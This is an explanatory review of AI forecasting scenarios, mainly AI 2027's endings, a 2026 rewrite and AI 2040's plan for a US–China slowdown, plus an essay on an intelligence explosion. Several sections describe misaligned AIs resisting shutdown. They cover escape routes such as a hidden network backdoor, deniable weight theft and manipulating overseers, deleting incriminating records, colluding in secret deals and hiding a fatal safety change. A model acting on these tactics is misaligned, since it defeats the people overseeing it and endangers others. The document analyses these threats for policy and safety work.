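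In the milestone table of *AI 2027*, the slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months, from December 2027 in the race ending to April 2028 in the slowdown ending. That is a short delay for avoiding extinction, but it depends on the researchers producing an aligned model by January. They train one misaligned model after another, reading each one's thoughts to see what went wrong, while AIs do all of the coding and most of the thinking. *AI 2027* estimates that hundreds of top researchers working without AI would need many years. If the work took even one year with AI help, DeepCent would probably be well ahead before OpenBrain had a safe model to race with.

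### The committee and the second decision to race

The merger also creates a more powerful Oversight Committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. Some members fantasize about taking over the world. The Spec is vague about whose orders an AI should follow, and seems to put the company's leaders at the top. A small group could secretly change it so that every later model was loyal to that group but still claimed to obey everyone else.

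To guard against one another, the members require the full committee to approve any change to the Spec, and the committee's orders outrank those of any single leader. Every member can read the logs of every other member's conversations with the AI, so nobody can get superhuman help with a plot. Because the new models think in English, a hidden loyalty would appear in their thoughts, just as misalignment would. Congress, the courts and the public have no seat on the committee, so these checks do little to protect them.

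In December the Chinese government fears that America's advantage in chips will soon be insurmountable. It wants both countries to slow down and is considering war if it cannot get that. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international inspectorate. The simplest workable way to check a deal is for inspectors to confirm that the chips in each data centre are switched off. Each side would expect the other to hide some chips, but a secret cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do research only about 5% as fast. But neither government wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts its engineers' assurances that the checks would work. They reach no agreement, and the United States tightens its export controls.

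Chinese leaders now face the decision that the Americans faced in October, but they have no lead that would give them time to slow down. They know about Agent-4 and suspect that DeepCent's own model is misaligned in the same way. Hundreds of experts claim to have a quick fix that wouldn't reduce performance. The leadership picks one that everyone in the room thinks will work, and it fails. OpenBrain makes the same mistake in the race ending, but a country that is behind has a stronger reason to make it.

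In February, four months after the government voted to slow down, the American President asks Safer-3 for advice. The AI lays out three strategies: hold back and let China overtake, race hard enough to defeat China, or make a deal. It adds that a deal would leave more room for caution, since it is not certain it can control its own successors. After consulting his advisers and the committee, the President chooses to race again, under the slogan "We win, they lose."

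OpenBrain builds the superintelligent Safer-4 in April. Researchers disagree about whether it is aligned, and AIs wrote most of the evidence that it is. Some of the alignment team beg for more time, but the company refuses because DeepCent is close behind. The committee faced nearly the same situation in the race ending, where it made a fatal choice. In this ending the gamble succeeds because AI 2027 makes Safer-4 aligned, though the characters have no sure way of knowing that it is.

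In July 2028, the American and Chinese AIs make a deal. DeepCent-2, China's latest model, secretly admits to Safer-4 that it is misaligned and offers to betray Beijing. Because Safer-4 is stronger, they agree that it will get most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. They also draft a public peace treaty that gives both countries nearly everything they want. Under the treaty, the two governments will replace their AI chips with ones that can run only Consensus-1, an AI that Safer-4 and DeepCent-2 design to enforce it. Safer-4 reports the whole deal accurately to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both governments sign, and the public in both countries is delighted.

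The Vice President wins the November election, and Americans then gain enormously from new medicines, robots and a basic income. Around 2030, China's own AIs sabotage its government's attempt to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously controlled by America.

The committee still controls the AIs, and *AI 2027* considers two ways this could end. Members who favour democracy could alert the press or Congress, and Congress might have enough influence to take back control, because a divided committee would not use the AIs for one side alone. Or the committee could keep its power for good. Some members would want to rule, others would fear that investigators would discover their past crimes, and their AI could offer them plans with very little risk of failure. *AI 2027* describes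 both outcomes as plausible and says the members would probably have settled the matter among themselves in 2028, before outsiders noticed. *AI 2040*, a later AI Futures Project work that recommends a different course, summarises the *AI 2027* prediction as extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

### How the team chose the endings

The team wrote the race ending using its usual method of asking what would most plausibly happen next. For the slowdown ending, the team went back to the vote and asked which path from there would most likely leave humans in control.

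The race ending reflects what the AI 2027 team expected a government to do. For the slowdown ending, the team started from the result and worked back to the events needed to reach it, so its success is not evidence that a slowdown would succeed. They acknowledge that this ending makes optimistic assumptions about alignment and needs luck, rude awakenings and decent people winning power struggles. They think voting to slow down is better than voting to race, but they reject many of the later choices in both endings.

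They also suspect that some real companies are aiming for something like one of these stories. From private conversations with staff at leading AI companies, they concluded that most did not expect to need a slowdown and were in effect hoping for the race ending, but with AIs that turn out to be aligned.

In an essay for MIRI, Harms calls the race the only realistic ending of the two and finds the slowdown full of "wildly optimistic miracles." Harms predicts that if either country rolled back its models, the other would leapfrog it, and that if both paused, opponents of the pause would take models to other countries and continue there. On this view, only a worldwide halt would work, and it would be extremely hard to arrange. Harms also criticizes the method behind both endings. A story that always takes the most plausible next step leaves out wars, scandals and sudden laws because each is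 individually unlikely, even though some such surprise is almost certain.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explains that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific ones are useful even when a particular one is improbable. The 6–4 vote is a very specific claim, more useful as a picture of a divided committee than as a prediction that any such committee will exist.

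### Would Agent-4 have let the committee decide?

One reader of *AI 2027* raised an objection that Kokotajlo thought was the best the team had yet received. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity and knows the methods for detecting misalignment, so it should realise that the safety team has caught it. The reader asked why Agent-4 would then do nothing about the memo, the hearings or the vote, and let OpenBrain lock its shared memory.

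Kokotajlo had considered this before publication and gave several possible reasons. Agent-4 might be superb at AI research but not good enough at office politics to get the result it wanted. The committee might decide out of Agent-4's sight and lock the memory before the AI could react. Escaping during the investigation would have been very risky. If Agent-4 could sway the committee, Kokotajlo said, the race ending already describes what would happen.

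The reader replied that doing nothing was risky too, and suggested three safer moves:

- Agent-4 could plant a hidden way back into the company's network, for use after a shutdown.
- It could let a competitor steal its weights in a way that it could plausibly deny.
- It could influence the people involved, by leaking embarrassing facts about committee members who favoured caution or by giving better advice to those who wanted speed.

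The reader also doubted that OpenBrain could plan, code and test the memory lock without the system in charge of security noticing. Kokotajlo agreed that the three moves were plausible, though perhaps riskier than the reader thought. None had come up in the team's wargames, possibly because the players lacked imagination. He accepted the last move as a reason to think the slowdown ending less likely.

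Harms expects even more resistance. In the MIRI essay, Agent-4 has read *AI 2027*, knows a committee may vote to shut it down, and escapes from its data centres as a precaution. It then campaigns to be recognised as a person, and countries such as India, Russia and Saudi Arabia offer to host it in exchange for its help.

The objection means that the timing of a government's decision matters as well as its content. If the suspected AI can read the committee's messages and advises its members, it helps shape the vote. A government would then have to separate the AI from its security, communications and advice before it began to deliberate. OpenBrain does none of this before the vote in either ending.

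### The 2026 rewrite

At the start of 2026 Steven Veld rewrote the story as the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), with Kokotajlo and Lifland heavily involved. In a comment published with it, Kokotajlo admits that in the original slowdown ending Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies." In Veld's version Agent-4 fights back, and OpenBrain has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. The dates stay the same, but alignment is slightly easier, AIs are more persuasive, and the government responds somewhat more competently.

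Competition changes what officials know and when they learn it. Companies that need customers and investors cannot keep their best models to themselves, so in May and June 2027 all three release agents that can do much of the work of software engineers, and unemployment jumps. A hospital network uses NeuroMorph's model to update the software that dispenses medication, and the model removes a rarely used safety check to make the system faster. Four patients die of overdoses. The company's records show that the model had identified the danger and did not mention it.

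The deaths lead to protests, and the White House places more federal staff in the companies. Congress acts months earlier than in the original, where it only reacts to the leaked memo in October. It requires AI companies to give the Department of Energy the weights of their most advanced models for national security testing, and provides $1.5 billion for research on understanding and controlling AI. When the memo about Agent-4 leaks on 10 October, the government already has the legal power to examine such a model and an agency to do it.

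A commenter on the AI Futures Project page thought Veld gave the public and the government too much credit. The commenter expected four deaths to be news for a day and thought it would take something like ten thousand to produce such a response, which even then might be the wrong one. The rest of the story depends heavily on four deaths being enough, because without the new law the President would again have little more than a leaked memo and the company's reply to it.

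After the leak, the President demands more evidence and orders the two leading models, Agent-4 and Elaris's Elara-3, to test each other. The Department of Energy isolates several copies of each and gives them both models' complete memories and records. Over a week, they run hundreds of tests that would have taken human researchers months to devise. Elara-3 becomes increasingly sure that Agent-4 is misaligned. But Agent-4 has already removed the worst evidence from its records, and it draws attention to everything suspicious about Elara-3. Human scientists can't tell for certain which to believe.

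Government experts combine their judgments in a report, which goes in full to the White House and selected committees of Congress and in redacted form to the public. They conclude that if either model is misaligned, it could probably protect its goals against any further training, so the only remedy would be to shut it down and train a new model by different methods. This rules out the chief executive's compromise in *AI 2027* and leaves the President to choose between a model that may be misaligned and no model.

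He decides that an AI "more likely than not to be misaligned" must not keep running, and orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4. Elara-3 continues under strict controls. For the first time, the US government seriously considers a pause with China and starts funding the technology needed to verify one.

The President's choice is easier than the original committee's because he can replace the leading model with a rival's that is only a month behind. Shutting down the leading model sets the country back much less than going back to Agent-3 would. Close competition usually gives each company a reason to cut corners, but here it also means the government does not depend on a single company's model. Veld thinks the extra pressure to race makes little difference in this story, since OpenBrain spends only 3% of its computing power on alignment even in the original scenario.

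But the President is wrong about America's lead. Agent-4 foresaw that it might be shut down, so it let Chinese hackers steal its weights, the kind of deniable theft proposed in the earlier objection. It then began working with DeepCent's model, which was also misaligned, and made it far more capable. In early November, American intelligence notices DeepCent's sudden improvement but doesn't know the cause. By then China is ahead for the first time. The President has followed a much better procedure than the committee in *AI 2027*, but neither he nor his experts know that the model he shut down is already beyond his control.

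In response, he uses the Defense Production Act to move most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris. The merged company uses 20% of its computing power for alignment and control, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of government staff and company leaders. Meanwhile, Agent-4 publishes its weights online and contacts dozens of governments. It tells them that the US government shut it down for refusing to serve American dominance, and that hosting it is their only way to avoid being left behind.

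The United States threatens sanctions against any country that runs Agent-4. It also offers 15% of its AI computing power to countries that accept inspections, and gives close allies limited votes on the Oversight Committee, which they never get in the original scenario. The allies accept. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse and begin using Agent-4 cautiously.

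On 4 December an Iranian drone swarm hits an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if American AI development continues. The United States has narrowly regained the lead, and its leaders are tempted to ignore the threats, much as the President ignores China's offer in the race ending. Elara-3 persuades them not to, arguing that misaligned AIs are behind many of the threats and do not fear retaliation as human leaders would.

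The three AIs then negotiate a deal that gives half of outer space to DeepCent's model, a quarter to Agent-4, and a quarter to the United States and its allies. Elara-3 reports this to the White House, which accepts it as the only way forward. The public treaty shuts down about 90% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2028 and cuts the fast connections between the remaining chips so nobody can use them for training. After a year of economic disruption and intrusive surveillance, Consensus-1 is running on most of the world's AI chips, and a speed limit on AI development replaces the ban. Humanity survives but has permanently lost three-quarters of the space it might have settled. Only the highest levels of the American government know this, and the official account is that worries about Agent-4 were exaggerated.

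Kokotajlo found the sequence a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar upheavals often occur in the team's wargames. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won, or that a world war might have followed. Veld was surprised that such a different middle led to an ending so similar to the original slowdown. He had tried one ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it served the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He could not tell whether that reflected reality or his lack of imagination. Because he took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* and worked with two of its writers, the similarity is only weak evidence that real governments would end up with such a treaty.

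## AI 2040: a president who proposes a slowdown deal to China

In *AI 2027*, the American president refuses a Chinese offer to pause. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the same team published in July 2026, a later president makes the offer and China accepts. Thomas Larsen led the project and wrote the scenario with Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo.

The AI Futures Project calls the scenario primarily a recommendation that governments carry out the plan, and it predicts what would happen if they did. In the story, companies build superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 because of the deal. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting the change to take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

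The fictional president acts in 2029, just in time. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, that he expected superintelligence sooner than Larsen, whose median forecast was 2030. If the team's later forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is right, a president who opened talks in 2029 would be at least a year too late to prevent automated AI research and could only try to slow what followed.

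### Testing a policy by writing the story

The team chose a story over a policy paper because of a method it calls scenario scrutiny. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, an October 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, describes the method as taking a proposal and trying to write a plausible, detailed story in which it makes the world better. If the writer gets stuck, the proposal probably has a weak point there, and finding it may help to fix it. The team thinks most plans for handling advanced AI fail this test. It also thinks few people try it, because testing your own plan may reveal embarrassing problems and testing a rival's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain.

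Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not one of its listed authors, explains its main rule in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under this rule, America makes only good choices, while every other country behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when it has reason to. Because the scenario assumes a president who wants a deal, it can only show whether the deal might hold.

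Dave Friedman criticizes this part of the scenario in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, arguing that a stress test cannot simply stipulate the political transformation on which the policy depends. The AI Futures Project has partly accepted that such assumptions need a defence. In a comment under its post on scenario scrutiny, it said that a plan might reasonably require a president to behave irrationally, as long as its writers argued that he probably would. By that standard, *AI 2040* needs an argument for why its president would be unusually wise, but it only assumes this through its rule about good choices.

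Another objection is to the story form. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide from a Japanese consultancy, reports that the AI policy commentator Séb Krier argued that a scenario locks in its assumptions and looks more coherent than the future it describes. The team replied that its plan leaves room to learn by trying things. This describes the plan fairly, but the governments in the story also tend to learn the right lessons.

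### What Washington knows by 2029

In AI 2040, American companies use AI agents alongside people in 2027, but human engineers still have to manage the agents. Congress passes an AI Transparency Act that does not change the AI race. By 2028, the data centres under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election. The candidates publicly debate what to do about it. AI 2040 leaves open who wins, but the winner carries out their campaign policy.

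Voters have seen the products, the spending and the first effects on jobs, and the winner of the election takes office with a mandate to act. So this president does not depend on a private briefing from one company, unlike the President in *AI 2027*, who does for eight months.

Alexander writes that several "Mythos moments", named after an Anthropic model, convince the government that events are spiralling out of control and that it cannot regain control while the race continues. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo mentions Mythos while describing how abruptly the Trump administration went from opposing almost all AI regulation to ordering a stop to the deployment of Claude because users might bypass its safeguards. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging because it shows that a government can suddenly do something completely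 different. It is good evidence that a White House can move fast, but halting one company's product is much easier for a president than admitting Chinese inspectors to American data centres.

The fictional government also acts earlier in the technology's development than the one in *AI 2027*, which recognises the intelligence explosion only when the research multiplier has reached 25. In *AI 2040*, an AI that can fully automate coding would not appear until early 2030 even if nobody slowed down, so the President has to act on a forecast and some frightening incidents. Acting early leaves more time for diplomacy, but it also makes it easier for sceptics in Congress and the companies to say that nothing irreversible is happening.

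To propose this deal, a president must believe that companies are racing to superintelligence and that AI policy is inseparable from rivalry with China. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see the problem this way. The reader thought most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects, and that the candidate with the simplest answer would win an election about AI. That answer might well be to seize the companies, which the Defense Production Act and past nationalizations would make legally possible. The reader also doubted that any government that truly believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

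Kokotajlo wants to avoid a government takeover because it could leave one man in charge of every AI. He told Lawfare that several leading companies in one country could easily become a monopoly, since the government could nationalize them all. He argues that even a power-hungry president, who might find that outcome attractive, should worry about losing the struggle for control to a chief executive or being ousted by someone else.

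### Why the President does not slow down alone

The candidates choose among five plans, which the team sets out in a flowchart. It starts by asking whether the United States should race through the intelligence explosion faster than China. Plans D, C and B follow from a yes, and Plans A and S involve a deal. Hamamoto reproduces estimates from one of the scenario's supplements, which also splits Plan C according to whether the government regulates:

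| Plan | What the United States does | Time from automated coding to AI able to take over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Authors' odds that it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D | Races at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend some of its lead on safety | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| C+ | Does the same with domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
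| B | Sabotages China's AI projects to gain time | 2 to 3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| S | Stops frontier development indefinitely | No estimate | No estimate | No separate estimate |

The times and the chances of avoiding a takeover are Lifland's median estimates, and he says he is very much not confident in their exact values. Five of the authors gave odds for what will happen, and all five rated the race the most likely path.

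In the story, analysts insist that if America slows down alone, China will continue and gain a dangerous strategic advantage. Kokotajlo puts the real American lead at about six months, so a president who must stay ahead can slow down by only a few months. Lifland estimates that a voluntary slowdown by the leading company would lengthen the most dangerous period by about five weeks, and domestic regulation by about six months.

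The team does not think that is enough to solve alignment. A misaligned AI may hide the problem, so developers cannot count on finding the fault through testing and then fixing it. Kokotajlo expects that they will have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps restart some training with a different design.

The team wrote a short story for each plan it rejects. In the Plan C story, the President promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives, China and other governments. A group of middle powers including Britain, France and India presses for a treaty, but the talks fail. Just before full automation, the leading company grudgingly pauses and its competitors catch up. The companies then tell the President that they can use 20% of their computing power for safety and still move comfortably faster than China, and the race resumes.

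Plan B goes wrong more violently. The President merges the major companies' staff and computing power into a single project under presidential control. Cyberattacks between the US and China lead to physical sabotage, and by 2031 advisers are pushing the President to either hand control to the AIs or move closer to war.

The United States and China also negotiate in the stories for Plans B, C and D. Those talks fail because China will not accept a deal unless it can check American compliance, which the United States refuses to allow. The Plan A president therefore differs mainly in being willing to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

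The team has more respect for Plan S, the indefinite halt, and says it might be better than Plan A. It prefers Plan A because it expects a shutdown deal to collapse eventually. During the halt, alignment researchers couldn't study more capable systems, so a new race would begin with less progress on safety.

### Why China accepts

In the 2029 chapter, which Hamamoto quotes, the President calls for an end to the "mad race toward superintelligence" and invites other countries to work with America. By then the Chinese leadership has been debating the same problems of lost jobs, social instability and a superintelligence that escapes control. It also fears what America might do to China if America gets superintelligence first. Alexander adds that an enforced tie would be an improvement for China because it is losing the race.

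Kokotajlo is less sure about China's real leaders. He thinks they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side, which would give them little reason to sign. He thinks two things could change their minds. They might be frightened by more incidents like the one in July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key. Or they might conclude that America's advantage in computing power will keep China behind until superintelligence arrives.

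If pressed, he would guess that the United States is more likely than China to refuse the deal. Americans may take loss of control more seriously, but the country in the lead finds it easier to believe that everything is fine. The winning President in *AI 2027* reasons this way. That reasoning makes the American offer less believable than the Chinese acceptance.

A commenter on Astral Codex Ten thought such a deal would take a right-wing president, just as only Nixon could have opened relations with China. Kokotajlo admits that the deal is unlikely, but points out that an alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union was just as unlikely until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. He expects the AI deal to resemble that wartime alliance, with hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact although neither side trusts the other. In his team's wargames, the two countries quite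 often agree to switch off their data centres, usually after an AI has gone rogue. *AI 2040* requires them to do so before anything that bad has happened.

### What the two governments agree to

In the first year, each side needs to know how much computing power the other has. Data centre owners and chipmakers declare their large purchases and sales, starting with companies that have bought more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, about $100 million worth. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that forecasters use as a unit of computing power. Each country inspects the other's sites. About 1% of the computing power sold has no known owner, mostly because of smuggling, so officials search satellite images for hidden data centres and offer cash and amnesty to anyone who comes forward. By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

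Meanwhile both countries stop all new training. Companies can keep running the models they already have, and technicians fit data centres with devices that detect training. Most of the world joins during the year, and the members call themselves the Consortium. In 2030 they restart research under four principles:

- **Buy time.** Members slow down whenever they need to in order to be confident that the next step is safe. This rules out an intelligence explosion.
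- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres. Customers' conversations stay private. Outsiders can then raise the alarm about a dangerous experiment, or about a model secretly loyal to its makers.
- **Spread AI widely.** With the methods public and progress limited, dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders.
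- **Keep progress reversible.** Members improve AI mainly by using more chips, because a government can switch off a data centre but can't recall an algorithm that has leaked.

The last principle also addresses a danger that the deal creates. The longer the deal lasts, the more chips the world has, and the faster a new race would go if the deal broke down. The team roughly guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast. With a hundred times the computing power, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 might take about five weeks.

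As a remedy, the team proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each country could destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. One option is to make new chips that stop working unless the rival keeps sending them a code. Another is for China to build in Canada and the United States in Mongolia, where the rival could seize the sites and the owner would wreck the chips rather than lose them. The aim is to return both sides to roughly where they were in 2029 without missile strikes on each other's territory.

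The team's biggest worry about verification is cheating. It considered a case in which the Chinese government hides smuggled chips beneath a hydroelectric power station, and calculated that the project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo adds an argument that does not depend on the exact number. If a tiny hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years, the huge open projects could get there in a few months, so anyone who fears the hidden project should fear having no deal even more.

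That argument works against a government that cheats to win, but a government might instead sign mainly to hold America back. The deal would already largely achieve this, since its rules limit American progress and help other countries catch up. The government could keep a small covert project as insurance and wait, without minding that it was a decade from superintelligence. If the deal then collapsed, both sides would lose their new data centres, but the hidden chips would survive. These would be few compared with the chips each country owned before 2029, so the cheat would not overtake America. But America would have given up years of its lead to a partner that never shared its reasons for slowing down.

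Better algorithms could weaken the deal without any cheating. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that if researchers can publish freely, they will probably find a way to make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and controlling large data centres would then no longer help. The commenter wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research, much as they restrict nuclear secrets. The team replied that the plan is meant to slow algorithmic progress, and that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe. The team is open to stricter rules if there is political will for them. The disagreement depends largely on how much progress is possible without huge numbers of chips, which nobody knows yet.

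The two leaders keep arguing after they sign the deal. In one scene by the AI Futures Project, American regulators want to ban a training method that Chinese regulators consider harmless. The President phones Xi Jinping, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts one too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes the scene and objects that the agreement then amounts to little more than transparency, with whoever has more power deciding each dispute. The outcome in the scene does depend a lot on the two leaders' tempers. But both can see what the other country's companies are doing, unlike the President in *AI 2027*.

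From 2030 to 2035 the Consortium lets AI improve gradually, then pauses again when AI matches the top human experts in every field. Alexander explains that AIs at this level should still be weak enough to control inside guarded data centres, with other AIs watching them, even if they are not fully aligned. They should also be capable enough to do most of the remaining alignment research. If they have not solved alignment by 2040, the pause can continue.

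Alexander gives several reasons for not slowing down further. Deals between rivals tend to break down. New START, the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. A hidden project also gets more dangerous over time, and better chips will eventually let a university-scale computer train a dangerous AI.

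### How likely the plan is, and how safe

80,000 Hours reports that the authors see a 5–20% chance of Plan A or something like it, while the supplement's estimate for Plan A itself is 3–15%. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if governments carry out the plan, and compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone.

The supplement gives a more pessimistic view of the danger. According to Hamamoto, the individual authors give Plan A a 70–81% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI, which implies a 19–30% chance of a takeover. These are all rough guesses, but they would still leave a president facing a substantial risk, though a lower one than in a race, which Lifland thinks would end in a takeover three times out of four.

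The deal also has to last for years. In the story, it runs for eleven years before anyone builds superintelligence, but Friedman notes that AI 2040's own analysis gives it about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten.

### Regulating at home first

Richard Ngo, another critic, thinks domestic AI issues may drive policy more than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and calls his own scenario "too DC-brained" because it assumes America cannot regulate AI until other countries do. Large parts of the American public already want heavy regulation whatever China does. He now thinks America should regulate at home first, see how China responds, and propose the deal if China races ahead. He told Lawfare that China would also be more likely to agree once America had a good version of the rules in force.

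This amounts to the unilateral slowdown that the fictional analysts reject. Kokotajlo replies that much of China's progress comes from America's. Chinese companies copy methods that American companies have shown to work, train their models on the outputs of American models and, he assumes, benefit from espionage. Slowing American research would therefore slow Chinese research too, though he concedes that China might catch up a little. If he is right, the analysts exaggerate the disadvantage of slowing down first. His claim is tentative, and it would become less true as Chinese companies made more discoveries of their own.

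In August 2026 the team published several tentative proposals for domestic rules. The government could order a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally. It could require companies to use, say, 70% of their computing power to serve customers. It could let companies automate AI research only with models at least nine months old, or have outside assessors enforce a limit on risk. In late September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that leading companies were using around half their computing power for AI research, and suggested cutting that to about 10%.

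He thinks the government could quickly enforce limits on computing power, because checking roughly what a data centre is doing takes little expertise. He also wants a law that lets the government stop an intelligence explosion, with a congressional committee or the Supreme Court overseeing the president's use of that power. In *AI 2040*, Congress does little before the deal except pass the transparency law, and everyone is saved by one person's decision.

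## Essays on preparing for an intelligence explosion

The outcome of *AI 2040* depends on one president's decision. Three essays from 2024 and 2025 discuss the government's response without using a fictional president, so they have to argue for what a government would or should do. They disagree about whether there will be a single decision and about who would restrain a government that wanted to race.

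### A century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how much AI could speed up technology as a whole, including medicine, weapons and energy. Will MacAskill is a philosopher, and he and Fin Moorhouse wrote the essay for Forethought, a research nonprofit. They think that, unless countries agree to slow down, AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. The estimate has several steps:

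1. The computing power in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5 times a year, and better algorithms cut the amount needed for a given result to a third each year. Together, these trends make training more than ten times as effective every year.
2. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, while the computing power available for running models grows 2.5 times. The world can therefore run about 25 times as many AI researchers of a given quality each year.
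3. Human research effort grows about 4% a year. While AI does little of the world's research, its growth hardly affects the total. Once AI contributes as much as people do, the total soon grows at nearly AI's rate.
4. Extra effort brings diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ideas first and people working in parallel get in one another's way. Allowing for both, a century of progress in a decade would take at least 600 times as much research effort by the end of the decade, which means nearly doubling it every year.
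5. Experiments, equipment and drug trials cannot speed up as much as thinking can. To allow for this, the two authors round the 600 up to 1,000 and multiply by ten.

The final requirement is a 10,000-fold increase over ten years, or about 2.5-fold a year. In the conservative case, training runs have stopped growing and efficiency improves more slowly than it does today, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold over a decade. One passage gives the low estimate as ten billion, while the table for the conservative case gives ten million; either figure exceeds the requirement. In the aggressive case, research effort grows 25-fold a year.

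The allowance for experiments is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. The conservative case would still produce a century of progress if the allowance were 1,000 instead of ten, but not if it were much above 10,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that overall progress is an average, so enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation-based biology could make up for none in medicine. This is fair as an average, but a government would probably find a century of progress in mathematics over ten years easier to handle than the same amount of progress in weapons.

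The paper's estimate does not depend on the runaway loop in *AI 2027*. For AI to keep accelerating through software alone, each doubling of research effort must at least double performance, and the paper puts the chance of this at roughly even. In the conservative case the loop never starts, so even an official who finds it far-fetched has a reason to prepare.

They expect AI to match human research effort within twenty years, and perhaps well within ten. When they wrote, the length of research tasks that AI could handle was doubling about every seven months. METR's November 2026 figure for the doubling time is 3.6 months, so this part of their case now looks too cautious.

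### Why governments would fall behind

To show how accelerated progress would affect decisions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 happening in ten years. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the Moon landing in mid-1929. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

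The difficulty is that people and institutions keep their old speed while technology accelerates. If everything sped up equally, people would simply live through the same history faster. The essay illustrates this with another version of its thought experiment, in which technology takes the full century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Elections and terms of office keep to their calendars, and institutions that learn by trial and error over a human lifetime no longer have time to do so. Very capable AI advisers would help, but a leader would still have to understand the advice, trust it and act on it.

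The officials in *AI 2027* face a much harder situation. OpenBrain reaches a multiplier of 70 in October 2027, so thirteen days, the actual length of the Cuban missile crisis, would bring two and a half years' worth of algorithmic progress.

### What can wait for better advice

A common answer is to concentrate on alignment and let an aligned superintelligence solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. Extra money spent now on searching for new drugs by hand will matter little once AI can do the searching. Nanotechnology and techniques for changing people's preferences will probably also come late, when governments have better advice. But they think other decisions cannot wait:

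- **Some dangers arrive before the help does.** A small group could use moderately capable AI to take over a country. The stronger AI that came later would then work for that group.
- **Some preparations take years however good the advice is.** Governments need time to negotiate treaties and set up institutions, and voters need an election to replace a reckless leader. Early rules also tend to last. The last significant agreement on outer space stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.
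- **Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win.** The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. Once one of them has superintelligence, it no longer has a reason to share.

Governments also need access to AI advice. In early 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Washington or London could not easily use the best publicly available models. Unless governments change their procurement and confidentiality rules, officials may face the hardest decisions with worse advice than AI companies have.

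The essay predicts a rapid series of hard-to-reverse choices rather than a single decision point. These choices concern weapons, concentration of power, the rights of digital minds and who owns resources in space. A government could decide correctly whether to race and still get several of the others wrong.

The nearest thing to a decision point in these essays is a "trigger point" that governments would agree on beforehand, such as when AIs have automated half the labour of machine learning researchers. This would address what the essays call the "boiling the frog" problem, in which each advance is too small to convince everyone that something serious is happening. They do not say what a government should do when AI reaches that point, though they suggest that limits on claiming resources in space could take effect once an intelligence explosion has begun.

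It would be hard to tell when AI had reached the proposed halfway mark. Cotra estimated in late 2026 that AI had sped up researchers' labour at Anthropic by at least four times. This could mean that people supply a quarter of the effective labour or less, which would put the company well past halfway. But it may not be, because people still do many kinds of work that AI cannot. A trigger point would need a precise definition and an agreed referee, or officials would argue about whether AI had reached it while the explosion continued.

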